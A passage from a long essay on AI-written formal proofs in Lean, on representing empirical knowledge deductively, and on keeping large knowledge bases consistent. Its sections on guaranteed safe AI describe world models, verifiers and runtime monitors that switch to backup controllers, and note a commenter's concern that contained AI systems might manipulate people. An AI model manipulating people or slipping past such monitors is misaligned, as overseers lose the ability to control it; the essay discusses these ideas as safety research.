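Math, Inc. then turned to sphere packing, the problem of fitting equal balls together as densely as possible. Maryna Viazovska solved it in 8 dimensions in 2016, and in 24 dimensions soon afterwards with several co-authors. Scientific American's *What happens when AI starts checking mathematicians' work* reports that she and Sidharth Hariharan began discussing a formalization in 2023. With colleagues, they split the eight-dimensional proof into many small tasks and posted them online for volunteers. Gauss finished formalizing that proof while they were still working on it.

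According to Math, Inc.'s *Completing the Formal Proof of Higher-Dimensional Sphere Packing* (2026), Gauss formalized the 24-dimensional case in two weeks with only the original paper as input, though it also searched the literature as needed. This expanded the project from 70,000 to about 200,000 lines. Gauss presumably benefited from the existing code and the human plan behind it, so the result is weaker evidence than it seems that Gauss could formalize a proof from a paper alone. Scientific American reports that the 24-dimensional code has since been verified, but this doesn't show how easily other people could build on it.

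The next jump in size came in June 2026. A month earlier, ChatGPT had disproved an Erdős conjecture about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Boris Alexeev of OpenAI then guided the company's Sol model to a complete formal proof. Kevin Buzzard reports in the Xena Project's *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* (2026) that Sol wrote 1.2 million lines of Lean in three weeks, whereas Mathlib took nine years to reach 2.3 million. Buzzard calls the code "sometimes horrible, although sometimes decent", but found that it proved some very hard number theory theorems that he had recently thought were far beyond reach.

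Fermat's Last Theorem took even more code. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that dozens of Claude agents completed the proof in 11 days in August 2026. They wrote 13 million lines of code, more than five times the size of Mathlib, and proved 30,300 theorems. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* adds that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms and leaves no gaps. The agents could draw on Mathlib and on a theorem that people had already proved. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) wrote that the achievement "hardly caused a stir". The agents' code averages about 430 lines per theorem, compared with about 23 lines per theorem or definition in Gauss's work on prime numbers. Harder mathematics may need longer proofs, but code on this scale is unlikely to be concise.

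### Why nobody has to read the whole proof

Buzzard's account of another result, also on the Xena Project blog, shows how people can trust so much code. In July, Sol found a counterexample that answered a 60-year-old question of Grothendieck's. Buzzard refused to read the informal proof and asked for a Lean version, which Claude Fable wrote within four hours. He made sure that the 1,076-line file contained nothing that could damage his computer, since Lean is also a programming language. In under five minutes, he then checked three things:

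- the theorem used only concepts defined in Mathlib
- it stated that a counterexample exists
- the proof compiled

He didn't need to read the proof. This worked because other mathematicians had already checked the definitions in Mathlib.

Fermat's Last Theorem is an even easier case, because its statement needs only whole numbers, addition and powers. The final theorem would still be correct even if some of Claude's other 30,300 theorems had misleading names or some of its new definitions were too narrow. In a knowledge base, people and programs would use each of those theorems, so each would need to mean what it appears to mean. Large formal proofs therefore show that AI systems can produce as much formal mathematics as a universal base would need, but they are much weaker evidence that the systems can produce entries faithful enough to include.

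### Formalizing a textbook

Min and colleagues found no benchmark for translating whole theories. Feng, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science*, have since made one, LCS-Bench, from a logic textbook by Jean Gallier. They didn't use Mathlib, so AI agents had to build nearly everything from the beginning. The result was about 85,000 lines of Lean.

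Human experts spent about six person-months dealing with more than 600 issues and rewriting roughly 30% of the major definitions, implicit assumptions and core theorems. The agents had often missed an assumption that the textbook stated once and then relied on for many pages. In other cases, the agents' statements were so loose that later lemmas became trivial to prove.

One of the errors concerned the logical rule for "every". To prove that every x has a property P, one can choose an arbitrary object y and prove P(y), but the proof mustn't assume anything about y. Without this condition, one could assume that y is odd and then use the rule to conclude that every number is odd. Gallier states the condition at the end of a long definition, and an agent left it out. Lean accepted the agent's definition because an incorrect set of rules can still be well-formed. Later an agent repeatedly failed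 to prove a theorem about the rules, and it couldn't tell whether the proof was hard or the definition was wrong. A human expert traced the failure to the missing condition.

Lean has completely checked the proofs of only 81 of the book's 145 formalized theorems and lemmas. (The paper also gives a figure of 86%, which may include proofs that rely on unproved lemmas.)

The team then tested 17 models on 327 items from the book. Each model received the text of an item, the Lean code it depended on and a template with the required names. The best models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.7, formalized 20.3% of the items correctly. When translating a whole subsection at once, every model scored below 10%. The checker rejects some correct answers because it compares them with a single reference, and newer models would probably do better. But these tasks left out much of the difficulty, because people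 had already repaired the earlier definitions.

### Formalizing a scattered literature

Unlike a textbook with one author and a consistent vocabulary, the proof that classifies the finite simple groups (the building blocks of all finite groups) is spread across hundreds of books and papers by about a hundred mathematicians. *FORMATHEORIA* (Nie, Zhang et al., 2026) used AI agents to formalize a substantial part of this proof. The agents were given three sources and found twelve more that the proofs relied on. The project produced more than 994,000 lines of Lean in about seven months.

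The agents found mistakes in the sources, including missing hypotheses and a wrong divisibility condition. A literal translation of these mistakes would be false or impossible to prove, so the agents had to work out what the author meant. They also had to reconcile different sources' definitions of the same object. They referred problems to people when they couldn't find a repair that the sources supported.

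A separate review step compared each translation with its source. In one part of the project, 11 of 14 sections failed their first review, even though Lean had accepted the code. In a test on ten items, the agents translated six correctly without review and nine with feedback from a reviewer. All ten were correct after the team let the system improve its reviewing instructions. Ten items are too few for a reliable estimate, but it is plausible that both changes help.

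The project also formalized the theorem that every finite group of odd order is solvable, which people had already proved in Rocq, another proof assistant. The AI version took less time to write, but its code is much longer. Nie and colleagues concede that building a library quickly doesn't make it concise or easy to reuse.

### How errors compound

Errors build up across definitions as they do across the steps of a long Cyc argument. If 100 definitions are each right with probability 0.99, independently, the chance that all are right is only about 37%. One early lemma in LCS-Bench depends on 79 earlier declarations, and at the same error rate the chance that all 79 are right would be about 45%. With 10,000 definitions, each would have to be right with probability 0.9999 for the chance that all are right to reach about 37%.

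Real errors are correlated, because an agent that misunderstands a convention will probably misunderstand it everywhere. This concentrates the errors in fewer theories, so a given theory is more likely to have none. However, one mistake near the bottom of a chain of dependencies can affect everything above it, and the longest chain in FormaTheoria has 458 steps.

Later work also exposes some errors, as when the faulty rule for "every" made a theorem impossible to prove. It is less likely to expose a definition that makes theorems too easy to prove, because no proof fails.

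*Definition Grounding in Theory-Level Auto-formalization* (Pan, Szegedy and colleagues, 2026) measured how late such problems appear. Its benchmark, ReuseBench, covers eight theories with 102 definitions and 410 later statements, which range from basic properties to research results. Five models formalized the definitions of each theory twice. GPT-5.6 Sol then tried to write the later statements in Lean, without proving them, and recorded every case where it had to work around or replace a definition. The researchers checked 20 of these cases by hand and agreed with all of them.

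The table shows how many sets of definitions worked for every later statement.

| Model | Using the textbook's wording | Using a cleaned-up version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 50.0% | 100.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 50.0% | 87.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 43.8% | 81.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 31.2% | 75.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.0% | 43.8% |
| Average | 40.0% | 77.5% |

Each model produced only 16 sets in each condition, so small differences between models mean little. Cleaning up the text has a much larger effect, which suggests that much of the difficulty comes from what textbooks leave unsaid, such as edge cases and standing assumptions. But the researchers used the later statements to decide what to add to the definitions, and someone formalizing a new field wouldn't have this hindsight.

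With the textbook's wording, problems with a definition affected 6.4% of the basic properties and 12.8% of the research-level results. A team could therefore build several layers on a wrong definition before discovering the error, and would then have to repair all of them.

Pan and colleagues also tested whether a language model could catch bad definitions early. A judge that saw only a set of definitions predicted correctly 65% of the time whether the set would work, barely better than the 62% it would have scored by approving everything. When it also saw formal statements of some basic properties, its accuracy rose to 85%. Writing and judging these statements cost about 11% as much as writing the definitions. Mathematicians do something similar when they check that a definition of "prime" includes 2 and excludes 1. Even with the statements, the judge missed about a quarter of the faulty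 sets.

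## Can knowledge of the physical and social world be represented deductively?

Applying deduction to the physical and social world means stating a theory formally, connecting its terms to measurements, and drawing conclusions from uncertain or incomplete facts. Unlike a formal definition of "prime", which a mathematician can test against the numbers, a formal theory of gases has to be tested against real gases, and no proof assistant can do that. Most work so far has gone into stating theories.

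### Physics, chemistry and economics in Lean

Joseph Tooby-Smith presented a Lean library for high-energy physics in *HepLean* (2024) and later renamed it PhysLean. The library is meant to hold physicists' definitions, theorems and calculations. Lean has no special structure for calculations, so each one is written as a theorem that one expression equals another.

One early topic was anomaly cancellation, a set of equations that the charges of elementary particles must satisfy for a quantum theory to be consistent. A family of particles in the Standard Model has 15 components, each with a number called its hypercharge. Six have 1/6, three have −2/3, three have 1/3, two have −1/2 and one has 1. One of the equations requires these to add up to zero:

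6·(1/6) + 3·(−2/3) + 3·(1/3) + 2·(−1/2) + 1 = 0

Lean can confirm the sum. Experiments have to show that real quarks and electrons have these charges.

Formalization can also expose mistakes in the mathematics. In 2026 Tooby-Smith reported an error that invalidates the main theorem of a widely cited 2006 paper. The theorem gave conditions under which a model with two Higgs fields is stable, meaning that its energy can't fall without limit.

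In chemistry, Bobbin and colleagues (2024), in *Formalizing Chemical Physics Using the Lean Theorem Prover*, worked through Irving Langmuir's theory of how gas molecules stick to a surface. Let S be the number of empty sites, A the number of occupied ones and P the pressure. Molecules land at the rate k₁PS and leave at the rate k₂A. At equilibrium the rates are equal, so A = KPS, where K = k₁/k₂. The occupied fraction is then:

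A/(S + A) = KPS/(S + KPS) = KP/(1 + KP)

The last step cancels S, so S must not be zero, and K exists only if k₂ is not zero. To prove the theorem in Lean, Bobbin and colleagues had to state mathematical conditions that the original work had left out. The physical assumptions, such as all sites being alike, remain premises of the theorem.

*Benchmarking Energy Calculations Using Formal Proofs* (2025) also presents a working program that computes the energy between simple atoms from the Lennard-Jones formula, V(r) = 4ε[(σ/r)¹² − (σ/r)⁶], where r is the distance between two atoms and ε and σ depend on the substance. The proofs are about real numbers, but the program has to round, so the researchers also compared its output with benchmark values from NIST, the American standards institute. Those values come from the same formula, so agreement shows that the program computes the formula correctly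 but doesn't show how closely argon atoms follow it.

The broadest check of published papers is in economics. In *ECONCSLIB* (Garg, 2026), AI agents formalized 20 papers on economics and computation, and parts of four others, in almost a million lines of Lean. Garg found no fatal mistakes, but the agents did find unstated assumptions, small errors that an extra condition could repair, and true theorems with incorrect proofs. In one paper, a strict inequality held only if certain probabilities stayed away from 0 and 1. For two of the partly formalized papers, the agents assumed standard results about computational complexity that no Lean library yet contained.

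Garg's sample probably understates how often economics papers contain serious errors, because he co-wrote 14 of the 20 papers and the other six are prominent and widely studied. People have also checked few of the translations. A language model checked the rest, and Garg warns that it may miss the same errors as the model that wrote them.

One of the 20 papers is David Gale and Lloyd Shapley's 1962 work on matching students with colleges. Their theorem takes everyone's preferences as given. Economists need surveys and experiments to find out what students want, or whether they report it honestly.

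Formalizing a scientific statement can also remove its scientific content. *FormalScience* (2026) gives an example from electrostatics, where a charge's potential energy comes from integrating the electric force along a path. The Lean version contains only the identity q(φ(r) − 0) = qφ(r), which is proved by subtracting zero.

Another example in *FormalScience* comes from quantum mechanics, where N = ½(q − ip)(q + ip) counts the units of energy in an oscillator. Here q and p are operators, and their order matters because qp − pq = i in suitable units. Multiplying out gives N = ½(q² + p² − 1). The Lean version declares q and p to be complex numbers, for which qp = pq, so the −1 disappears. That term accounts for the energy an oscillator keeps even in its lowest state, which is one of the main differences between quantum and classical physics.

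### From a formal model to measurements

Jones writes in a draft for SPaDE that HOL users already take for granted that they can model empirical phenomena in it as precisely as they need. He allows for limits due to complexity, human frailty and the state of the art. This is plausible as a claim about expressive power. Users can define real numbers and differential equations in HOL, and can state a measurement with its margin of error, such as 4.99 ≤ m ≤ 5.01 for a mass in kilograms.

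But HOL can express a false model just as precisely. A knowledge base could contain both Newton's theory of gravity and Einstein's, and the kernel would accept correct proofs from either. Someone still has to compare the predictions with observations.

Deduction can only partly help us compare a theory with observations. Suppose a theory T and background assumptions A together imply an observation O, and O turns out to be false. Then T or A must be false, but logic doesn't determine which. In the 19th century, Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted. The faulty assumption was that the list of planets was complete, and astronomers found Neptune. Mercury strayed from its predicted orbit too, and some astronomers looked for another planet. This time the theory was at fault, and Einstein's general relativity explained the orbit in 1915. A formal knowledge base could have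 helped by listing every assumption behind both predictions, but it couldn't have determined which one to give up.

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that people often forget this gap when they talk about proving that a machine is safe. Engineers used formal methods to show that the landing software of the Perseverance Mars rover had no internal bugs, but this did not prove that the rover would land safely, because a faulty transistor could still have ruined the landing. According to figures Dickson cites, about half of all Mars missions have failed and software accounts for about 20% of the risk, so perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from 50% to about 40%.

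The gap exists even inside a computer. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) notes that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the hardware. In a Rowhammer attack, for example, a program reads one row of memory so often that bits in neighbouring rows flip. A proof about a program normally assumes that memory keeps its contents until something writes to it.

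### The frame and qualification problems

Even with a good model, a reasoner needs to know what an action will change. Suppose a household robot knows that pressing a kettle's switch boils the water if the kettle is plugged in. Writing do(a, s) for the situation after action a in situation s, we get:

PluggedIn(s) ⇒ Boiled(do(press, s))

The robot also knows that there is a cup on the table. Nothing in the rule implies that the cup will still be there after the robot presses the switch, so someone has to add:

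CupOnTable(s) ⇒ CupOnTable(do(press, s))

With 100 kinds of action and 200 facts that can change, there are 20,000 pairs of an action and a fact. Most actions don't affect most facts, so nearly every pair needs a rule saying that the action leaves the fact unchanged. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes named this the frame problem in 1969.

Raymond Reiter published a neat solution in 1991, which is to list everything that can change each fact:

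PluggedIn(do(a, s)) ⇔ [a = plug ∨ (PluggedIn(s) ∧ a ≠ unplug)]

Now 200 rules replace 20,000, and they are ordinary deductive logic. This version of the frame problem is therefore no obstacle to a formal knowledge base, as long as people can list every cause of each change, including unlikely ones such as a cat pulling out the plug.

The qualification problem is harder. The robot's first rule is false, because the water won't boil if there is a power cut, a blown fuse, a broken heating element or no water in the kettle. We can add an exception for each of these, but nobody can finish the list. Even if someone could, the robot would have to prove that none of the exceptions applied before it could expect hot water. McDermott's flat car battery is an example of the same problem.

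### Defeasible logics

Defeasible logics let the robot assume that nothing is wrong until it learns otherwise. One of them, McCarthy's circumscription, is a formula of higher-order logic. Let e range over occasions when someone presses the switch of a plugged-in kettle, and let Ab(e) mean that something about the occasion is abnormal. The robot's theory T(Ab, Boils) is:

∀e (¬Ab(e) ⇒ Boils(e))

Circumscription adds that as few occasions are abnormal as the theory allows:

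T(Ab, Boils) ∧ ¬∃q ∃b (T(q, b) ∧ q ⊂ Ab)

Here q ⊂ Ab means that q applies only to occasions that Ab applies to, and not to all of them. To show that the water boils, let q apply to no occasions and b to all of them. Then T(q, b) is true, so q ⊂ Ab is false. Since q applies to no occasions, Ab must apply to none either, and therefore the water boils every time.

Now suppose the robot learns that the fuse has blown on occasion e₁. It adds Ab(e₁) to the theory, so q can no longer be empty and Boils(e₁) no longer follows.

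The kernel can check both steps of this reasoning and never has to withdraw a theorem, as in Steen and Fuenmayor's embedding of argumentation. But the formula has to contain everything relevant that the robot knows, so each new fact may require a new proof, which would be a lot of work in a knowledge base with a million entries.

Other defeasible logics are harder to fit into a proof checker. In Reiter's default logic (1980), a rule can let the reasoner conclude that the water boils if this is consistent with everything else the reasoner accepts. To apply the rule, the reasoner has to show that there is no proof that the water doesn't boil. Provability is undecidable, so no general method can show this. A kernel that only checks finished proofs also can't confirm that such a step is correct.

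Defaults can also conflict. Suppose the kettle is plugged in, the robot waits a minute and then presses the switch, and facts persist unless there is an exception. We expect the kettle to stay plugged in and the water to stop being cold, which is one exception. But if the plug somehow comes out during the wait and the water stays cold, that is also one exception. Minimizing exceptions doesn't favor either outcome, so it isn't enough to show that the water boils. Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott discovered this problem in 1987, using an example about a gun. Later logics avoid it, mostly by representing causes explicitly.

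### Why probable facts can't simply become axioms

A default rule doesn't record how likely an exception is, so small chances of error can accumulate unnoticed when a conclusion depends on many defaults. Suppose a building has 1,000 steel beams, each sound with probability 0.999. An engineer might reasonably enter the soundness of each beam as an axiom. A prover can then derive that all 1,000 beams are sound, and the kernel will accept the proof. If defects are independent, the conclusion has a probability of only 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%.

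Defects usually aren't independent. If they only occur in all the beams at once, because of a bad batch of steel, the probability that all the beams are sound is 99.9%. If no two beams are ever defective together, it could be as low as zero, since 1,000 × 0.001 = 1. So we can infer almost nothing about the whole building from the probabilities for individual beams, and the axioms don't contain even those probabilities.

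Suppose an inspector then reports that at least one beam is cracked, without saying which. The knowledge base now contains a contradiction, although each of its entries is still very probably true. The philosopher Henry Kyburg described the same problem in 1961 using lottery tickets, each of which will almost certainly lose.

One remedy is to put the probabilities into the theory. Higher-order logic can express probability theory, so the axioms can specify that each beam is sound with probability 0.999 and that defects are independent. The prover then derives the 37% as a theorem. This works well when someone has built a probabilistic model of the situation, but it doesn't help with questions the model doesn't cover, such as how probable its underlying theory is.

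### Probabilities for higher-order sentences

Marcus Hutter, John Lloyd, Kee Siong Ng and William Uther (2013), in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, assigned probabilities directly to sentences of higher-order logic. Theorems get probability 1, and the probability that either of two incompatible sentences is true is the sum of their probabilities. They also wanted a reasoner to learn general laws from examples, which requires two further conditions.

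Take the law that every piece of copper conducts electricity, and suppose we number the pieces 1, 2, 3 and so on. One condition is that the law has some positive probability to begin with. The other, named after the logician Haim Gaifman, is that as n grows, the probability that the first n pieces all conduct approaches the probability of the law. After n successful tests, the probability of the law is:

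P(law | first n conduct) = P(law) / P(first n conduct)

Suppose the law has a prior probability of 0.01, and the prior probability that the first 20 pieces all conduct is 0.02. If all 20 do conduct, the probability of the law rises to 0.01/0.02 = 0.5. Under Gaifman's condition, the prior probability that the first n pieces all conduct approaches 0.01 as n grows, so the probability of the law approaches 1 as tests keep succeeding. Without the condition, that prior probability could stay at 0.02 forever, and no number of successful tests would raise the probability of the law above 0.5.

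Hutter and his co-authors proved that probabilities with all these properties exist, but programs can't compute them in general. Gaifman's condition implies that a general statement is certain if each of its instances is certain. In arithmetic, where the numerals name every number, the condition gives probability 1 to every true statement, including those with no proof. A program that computed these probabilities could therefore settle every arithmetical question, which Gödel's theorem rules out. Their result describes what an ideal reasoner would believe, and any real system would have to approximate it.

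### Logical induction

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) drops Gaifman's condition and gives a computable method for handling uncertainty about what follows from known axioms. For example, the 10¹⁰⁰th decimal digit of π is fixed, but someone who can't compute it has no better estimate than a 10% chance that it is a 7.

The method works like a betting market. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, and its price is the sentence's current probability. Each day, a theorem prover may prove or disprove more sentences, and the market sets new prices. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses are bounded but its possible gains are not. The market is a logical inductor if no trader whose strategy runs in polynomial time can exploit it.

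Suppose the market kept charging 50 cents for shares in "this digit of π is 7", for later and later digits. A trader could sell one share for each digit and would pay out $1 about one time in ten, for an average profit of 40 cents per share. To prevent this, the price has to approach 10 cents, unless some fast strategy can predict the digits better.

Garrabrant and his colleagues showed that an inductor's prices always converge and that their limits obey the laws of probability. An inductor can also recognise a pattern before it has the proofs. If a fast program prints an endless list of theorems, the inductor learns to give them high probability about as fast as the program prints them, even if finding each proof would take far longer.

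Their algorithm simulates more and more traders and searches for suitable prices by brute force, so it is far too slow for practical use. There is also no general way to calculate how long the prices take to settle. If there were, a program could compute the final prices to any accuracy. Theorems have a final price of exactly 1, and all other sentences have a final price below 1. The program could therefore decide whether any sentence is provable by searching for a proof while computing the final price more and more accurately, stopping when it found a proof or showed that the price was below 1. This is impossible because provability is undecidable.

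Systems in use today, such as probabilistic programs, give up much of this generality for speed. They reason about the quantities in a particular model, and someone has to decide what the model includes.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Guaranteed safe AI is the most demanding proposal for applying proof to the world. Dalrymple and colleagues, who include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Christian Szegedy, think tests alone can't show that a powerful AI system is safe, because testers may miss a dangerous case. They want developers to provide a quantitative guarantee based on a world model, a safety specification and a verifier.

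The world model describes what could happen as a result of the AI system's actions. The specification defines which outcomes are acceptable, and the verifier provides evidence that the system meets the specification. For a self-driving car, the model would cover other drivers, the weather and the car's own parts. The specification might be a ranked list of traffic and safety rules. If something happened outside the model, a backup system would take over and follow a smaller set of rules.

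The strongest guarantees have roughly the following form, where M is the set of worlds that the model allows and p is the highest acceptable risk:

∀w ∈ M, P_w(violation) ≤ p

A kernel can check a proof of this statement. To conclude anything about the real world, we also have to believe that M contains the real world or something close enough to it, and no proof can establish that. A larger M makes this easier to believe but the guarantee harder to prove.

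Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of building each part. The options for world models range from having none, through simulators that nobody can inspect, to models proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics. The highest-ranked specification captures everything people might want in every context. They hope AI can do much of the work, and for the verifier they suggest Szegedy's loop of translating the mathematical literature and training a prover on it. A large formal knowledge base would help most with the verifier, since it could supply the mathematics for the proofs.

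They also show how to allow for an unreliable model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a guarantee over n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001 and 1,000 steps, this bound is about 37%, the same as for the steel beams. Raising the bound to 99% requires an ε of about 0.00001, and only experience can show that a model is that reliable.

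### Criticisms and replies

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing library, says in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that a world model only moves the problem, since someone must show that the model matches reality. He would rather spend the time analysing particular threats directly. He also points out that neural networks are far too large for today's verification tools. This objection is weaker against guaranteed safe AI, because the verifier can check a system's outputs instead of the network itself.

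Dickson thinks that precisely predicting whether a new virus's DNA sequence could harm people would require simulating a whole human body, with about 36 trillion cells, over several years. In 2022 researchers simulated one very simple cell for 20 minutes of its life. The data needed to start a whole-body simulation are also missing. Google scientists spent years mapping about a millionth of a human brain, and the map took up 1.4 petabytes.

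A reader of Dickson's essay objects in a comment that he attacks a more ambitious proposal than the one Dalrymple and colleagues made, which was for a DNA synthesizer that provably can't produce certain pathogens. Agustín Martinez Suñe, who now works on a British programme in this area, adds that the approach doesn't require a failure rate of 0%, because the specification can set a limit on the probability of harm.

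*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by a co-author of the original paper, gives the fullest answer. It accepts that the guarantees are about a model, but argues that the model must be accurate but need not be exact. For example, a model that says only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be right without predicting the temperature. For viruses, one could examine every pair of a viral protein and a protein on the surface of human cells. If no pair lets the virus into a cell, it can't infect anyone, and showing this doesn't require simulating a body. The test would err on the side of safety, wrongly rejecting some useful gene therapies.

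This is a good answer to the demand for exact simulation. It doesn't fully answer Hatfield-Dodds, because someone still has to show that the list of proteins is complete and that the calculated interactions match real ones. The test also covers only one way of causing harm, and Dickson mentions that someone might instead use gene-editing tools to insert a harmful sequence directly into a cell's DNA. The co-author concedes that the full scheme is beyond current capabilities.

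The co-author's other main defence is to monitor the system after deployment. A monitor compares observations with the model's predictions and switches to a cautious backup controller if they diverge. The verifier then only has to prove, before each action, that the backup could still bring the system back to safety afterwards, rather than that the main controller will stay safe for years. If the backup works and the monitor detects trouble in time, this answers Dickson's complaint that guarantees would cover only short periods.

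Dalrymple and colleagues add that if AI systems can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. But a dangerous plan only has to succeed once, by one course of action, while a guarantee has to cover every course of action the system could take. The system's world model may also be in a form that people can't inspect.

The two sides disagree less about where the method works. According to the reply to critics, it suits areas where the science is well understood and behaviour isn't chaotic, such as electricity grids and supply chains. It doesn't suit chatbots, or problems that depend on what particular individuals do. A commenter on the reply asked how anyone could write a cautious but accurate model of human psychology, since the method is meant to contain AI systems that might manipulate people. A system that returns only answers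 it can prove correct and unique would have little opportunity to manipulate people, but few questions about people have such answers.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). David Dalrymple designed the programme and initially led it. It began in 2024 with plans to develop mathematical tools, train specialised AI systems to use them, and demonstrate the results on physical systems.

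ARIA has since dropped much of this plan. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general AI models had improved faster than he expected, so he saw less value in paying a team to train specialised ones. ARIA cancelled that part and moved its £18 million to the tools. It also cancelled a second round of funding for physical applications, although projects from the first round continue. Nora Ammann has taken over as director, and Dalrymple is now an adviser. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, Ammann adds that international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind verified safeguards had become less likely.

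The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists eight projects, with £22 million in funding, that will test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. This is a sensible place to start, because people designed these systems and can describe them much more exactly than a city or a human body. Ammann notes that verified software in an earlier American programme withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, even on a crewed helicopter.

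ARIA said it changed direction because of the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cyberattacks, so the change doesn't show that modelling the physical world failed. But the strongest claims for guaranteed safe AI now lack the demonstration that the programme was meant to provide.

The tools ARIA is funding resemble the knowledge base that Jones wants. AI agents would store models, specifications and proofs in a shared database, which would check the proof of each theorem before accepting it. ARIA hopes to base the common language on category theory rather than higher-order logic, and to include both probabilities and unquantifiable uncertainty. The programme ends in late 2027, and Ammann lists climate, disease and economic models among the later uses. Ammann suggests that in those fields, where evidence comes from many sources and causes are uncertain, verifiers may have to check whether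 a model is consistent rather than correct.

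## Can a very large knowledge base be kept consistent?

A knowledge base can be consistent and still be wrong about the world, so consistency is a much weaker requirement than correctness. But consistency is essential if the knowledge base uses classical logic, where a contradiction implies every statement (a principle logicians call explosion).

### From two heights to any conclusion

Suppose source A gives the height of a mountain m as 8,848 metres, source B gives it as 8,849, and someone enters both figures as axioms. Let Q be any statement at all:

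1. height(m) = 8,848, an axiom
2. height(m) = 8,849, an axiom
3. 8,848 = 8,849, from lines 1 and 2, replacing equals
4. 0 = 1, subtracting 8,848 from both sides
5. 0 = 1 or Q, from line 4
6. Q, from line 5, because arithmetic proves that 0 = 1 is false

The same six lines prove Q whether Q is "this bridge will hold" or "this bridge will not hold", and the kernel accepts either proof because every step is valid.

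The simplest repair is to record what each source reports:

- Reports(A, m, 8,848)
- Reports(B, m, 8,849)

These two axioms are consistent, since different sources can report different numbers, though at least one of the sources is wrong. If the last argument of Reports were a sentence instead of a number, a source that is wrong would count as reporting every false sentence. This is because ordinary higher-order logic has only two truth values, so all false sentences have the same value.

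The repair removes most of the useful conclusions. The base no longer implies anything about the mountain's height, not even that it is over 8,000 metres. To recover such conclusions, someone has to add a rule for inferring facts from reports. The rule "Whatever a source reports is true" would restore the contradiction. A weaker rule, "Every report is right to within 2 metres", avoids it and implies that the height is between 8,847 and 8,850 metres. This shows that the mountain is over 8,000 metres high, but not whether it is taller than a neighbour of 8,849 metres.

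Many disagreements have no such middle ground. If one textbook says a drug is safe in pregnancy and another says it isn't, the knowledge base can support only the conclusion that they disagree. *Inconsistency Monitoring in a Large Scientific Knowledge Base* (Chaudhri, Katragadda and colleagues, 2014) describes clashes as inevitable in a large scientific base, because ways of modelling a subject change over time and the base contains both old and new ones.

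### Why definitions are safer than axioms

Mathematical libraries mostly avoid this problem because they grow by definition. HOL starts with a few axioms, and nearly everything after that is a conservative extension. To add a constant c, a user gives an equation c = t that meets three conditions:

- c is a new name, and t uses only existing ones.
- t has no free variables.
- Every type variable in t also appears in the type of c.

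The first condition rules out c = c + 1, which would give 0 = 1 after subtracting c. The third rules out defining c as the truth value of "there are two different things of type α", where α can stand for any type. Such a c would have to be false, because α could be a type with one member, and also true, because α could be the type of truth values.

A user can also add a new type by picking out a set of existing objects, after proving that the set isn't empty. The proof is necessary because HOL assumes that every type has a member.

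An equation that meets the three conditions can't introduce a contradiction. Replacing c with t throughout any proof that uses c gives a proof in the old vocabulary, so if 0 = 1 is provable in the new theory, it was already provable in the old one.

Facts about the world can't be added to a knowledge base as definitions. A definition can make c a name for the number 8,848, but stating that a particular mountain is 8,848 metres high requires an axiom. Each new entry in a base of empirical knowledge therefore risks making it inconsistent.

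Even the rules for definitions can have holes. Isabelle/HOL lets a user declare a constant first and define it later, and lets one constant have different definitions at different types. In 2015 Ondřej Kunčar and Andrei Popescu showed that this led to a contradiction:

1. Declare a truth value c, without defining it yet.
2. Define a type T whose members are the members of the set {true, c}. The set contains "true", so it isn't empty.
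3. Define c as "T has two different members".

If c is true, the set is {true}, so T has one member and c is false. If c is false, the set is {true, false}, so T has two members and c is true. Isabelle checked for circular definitions but missed this one because it runs through both a constant and a type.

Paulson and colleagues recount that Steven Obua had already found in 2006 that Isabelle accepted inconsistent definitions, and that its developers added a check in response. Kunčar and Popescu extended the check and proved on paper that the extended version was sufficient. In *A Mechanised Semantics for HOL with Ad-hoc Overloading* (2020), Åman Pohjola and Gengelbach gave the first machine-checked consistency proof for this kind of logic and corrected a few details of the earlier argument. The guarantee is still slightly weaker than for plain HOL. According to *Mechanisation of Model-theoretic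 Conservative Extension for HOL with Ad-hoc Overloading* (2021), a new definition in plain HOL never changes the meaning of existing symbols, but in Isabelle/HOL this holds only for symbols that don't depend on the new definition.

### Gödel's second incompleteness theorem

A conservative extension is consistent only if the theory it extends is consistent, so the consistency of HOL itself matters. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, HOL can't prove its own consistency if it is consistent. Let T be a consistent formal system that contains a reasonable amount of arithmetic (Peano Arithmetic is more than enough), and let Con(T) be the arithmetical statement that 0 = 1 has no proof in T. Then T can't prove Con(T).

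The proof builds on the first theorem, for which Gödel constructed a sentence G that is equivalent to "G has no proof in T" and showed that if T is consistent, G has no proof in T. That argument is elementary enough to carry out inside T, so T proves Con(T) ⇒ G. If T also proved Con(T), it would prove G, which a consistent T can't do.

Even if a system could prove its own consistency, the proof would be no reason to trust it, because an inconsistent system can prove every statement, including its own consistency.

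Logicians can prove relative consistency, which means that if one system is consistent, so is another. The model of HOL within ZFC shows this for HOL, because any contradiction in HOL would yield a contradiction in ZFC. *Lean4Lean* (2024) cites a similar proof by Mario Carneiro for Lean, relative to ZFC with inaccessible cardinals. Confidence in HOL or Lean then depends on confidence in ZFC or its extension, and the main evidence for ZFC's consistency is that mathematicians have used it for about a century without finding a contradiction.

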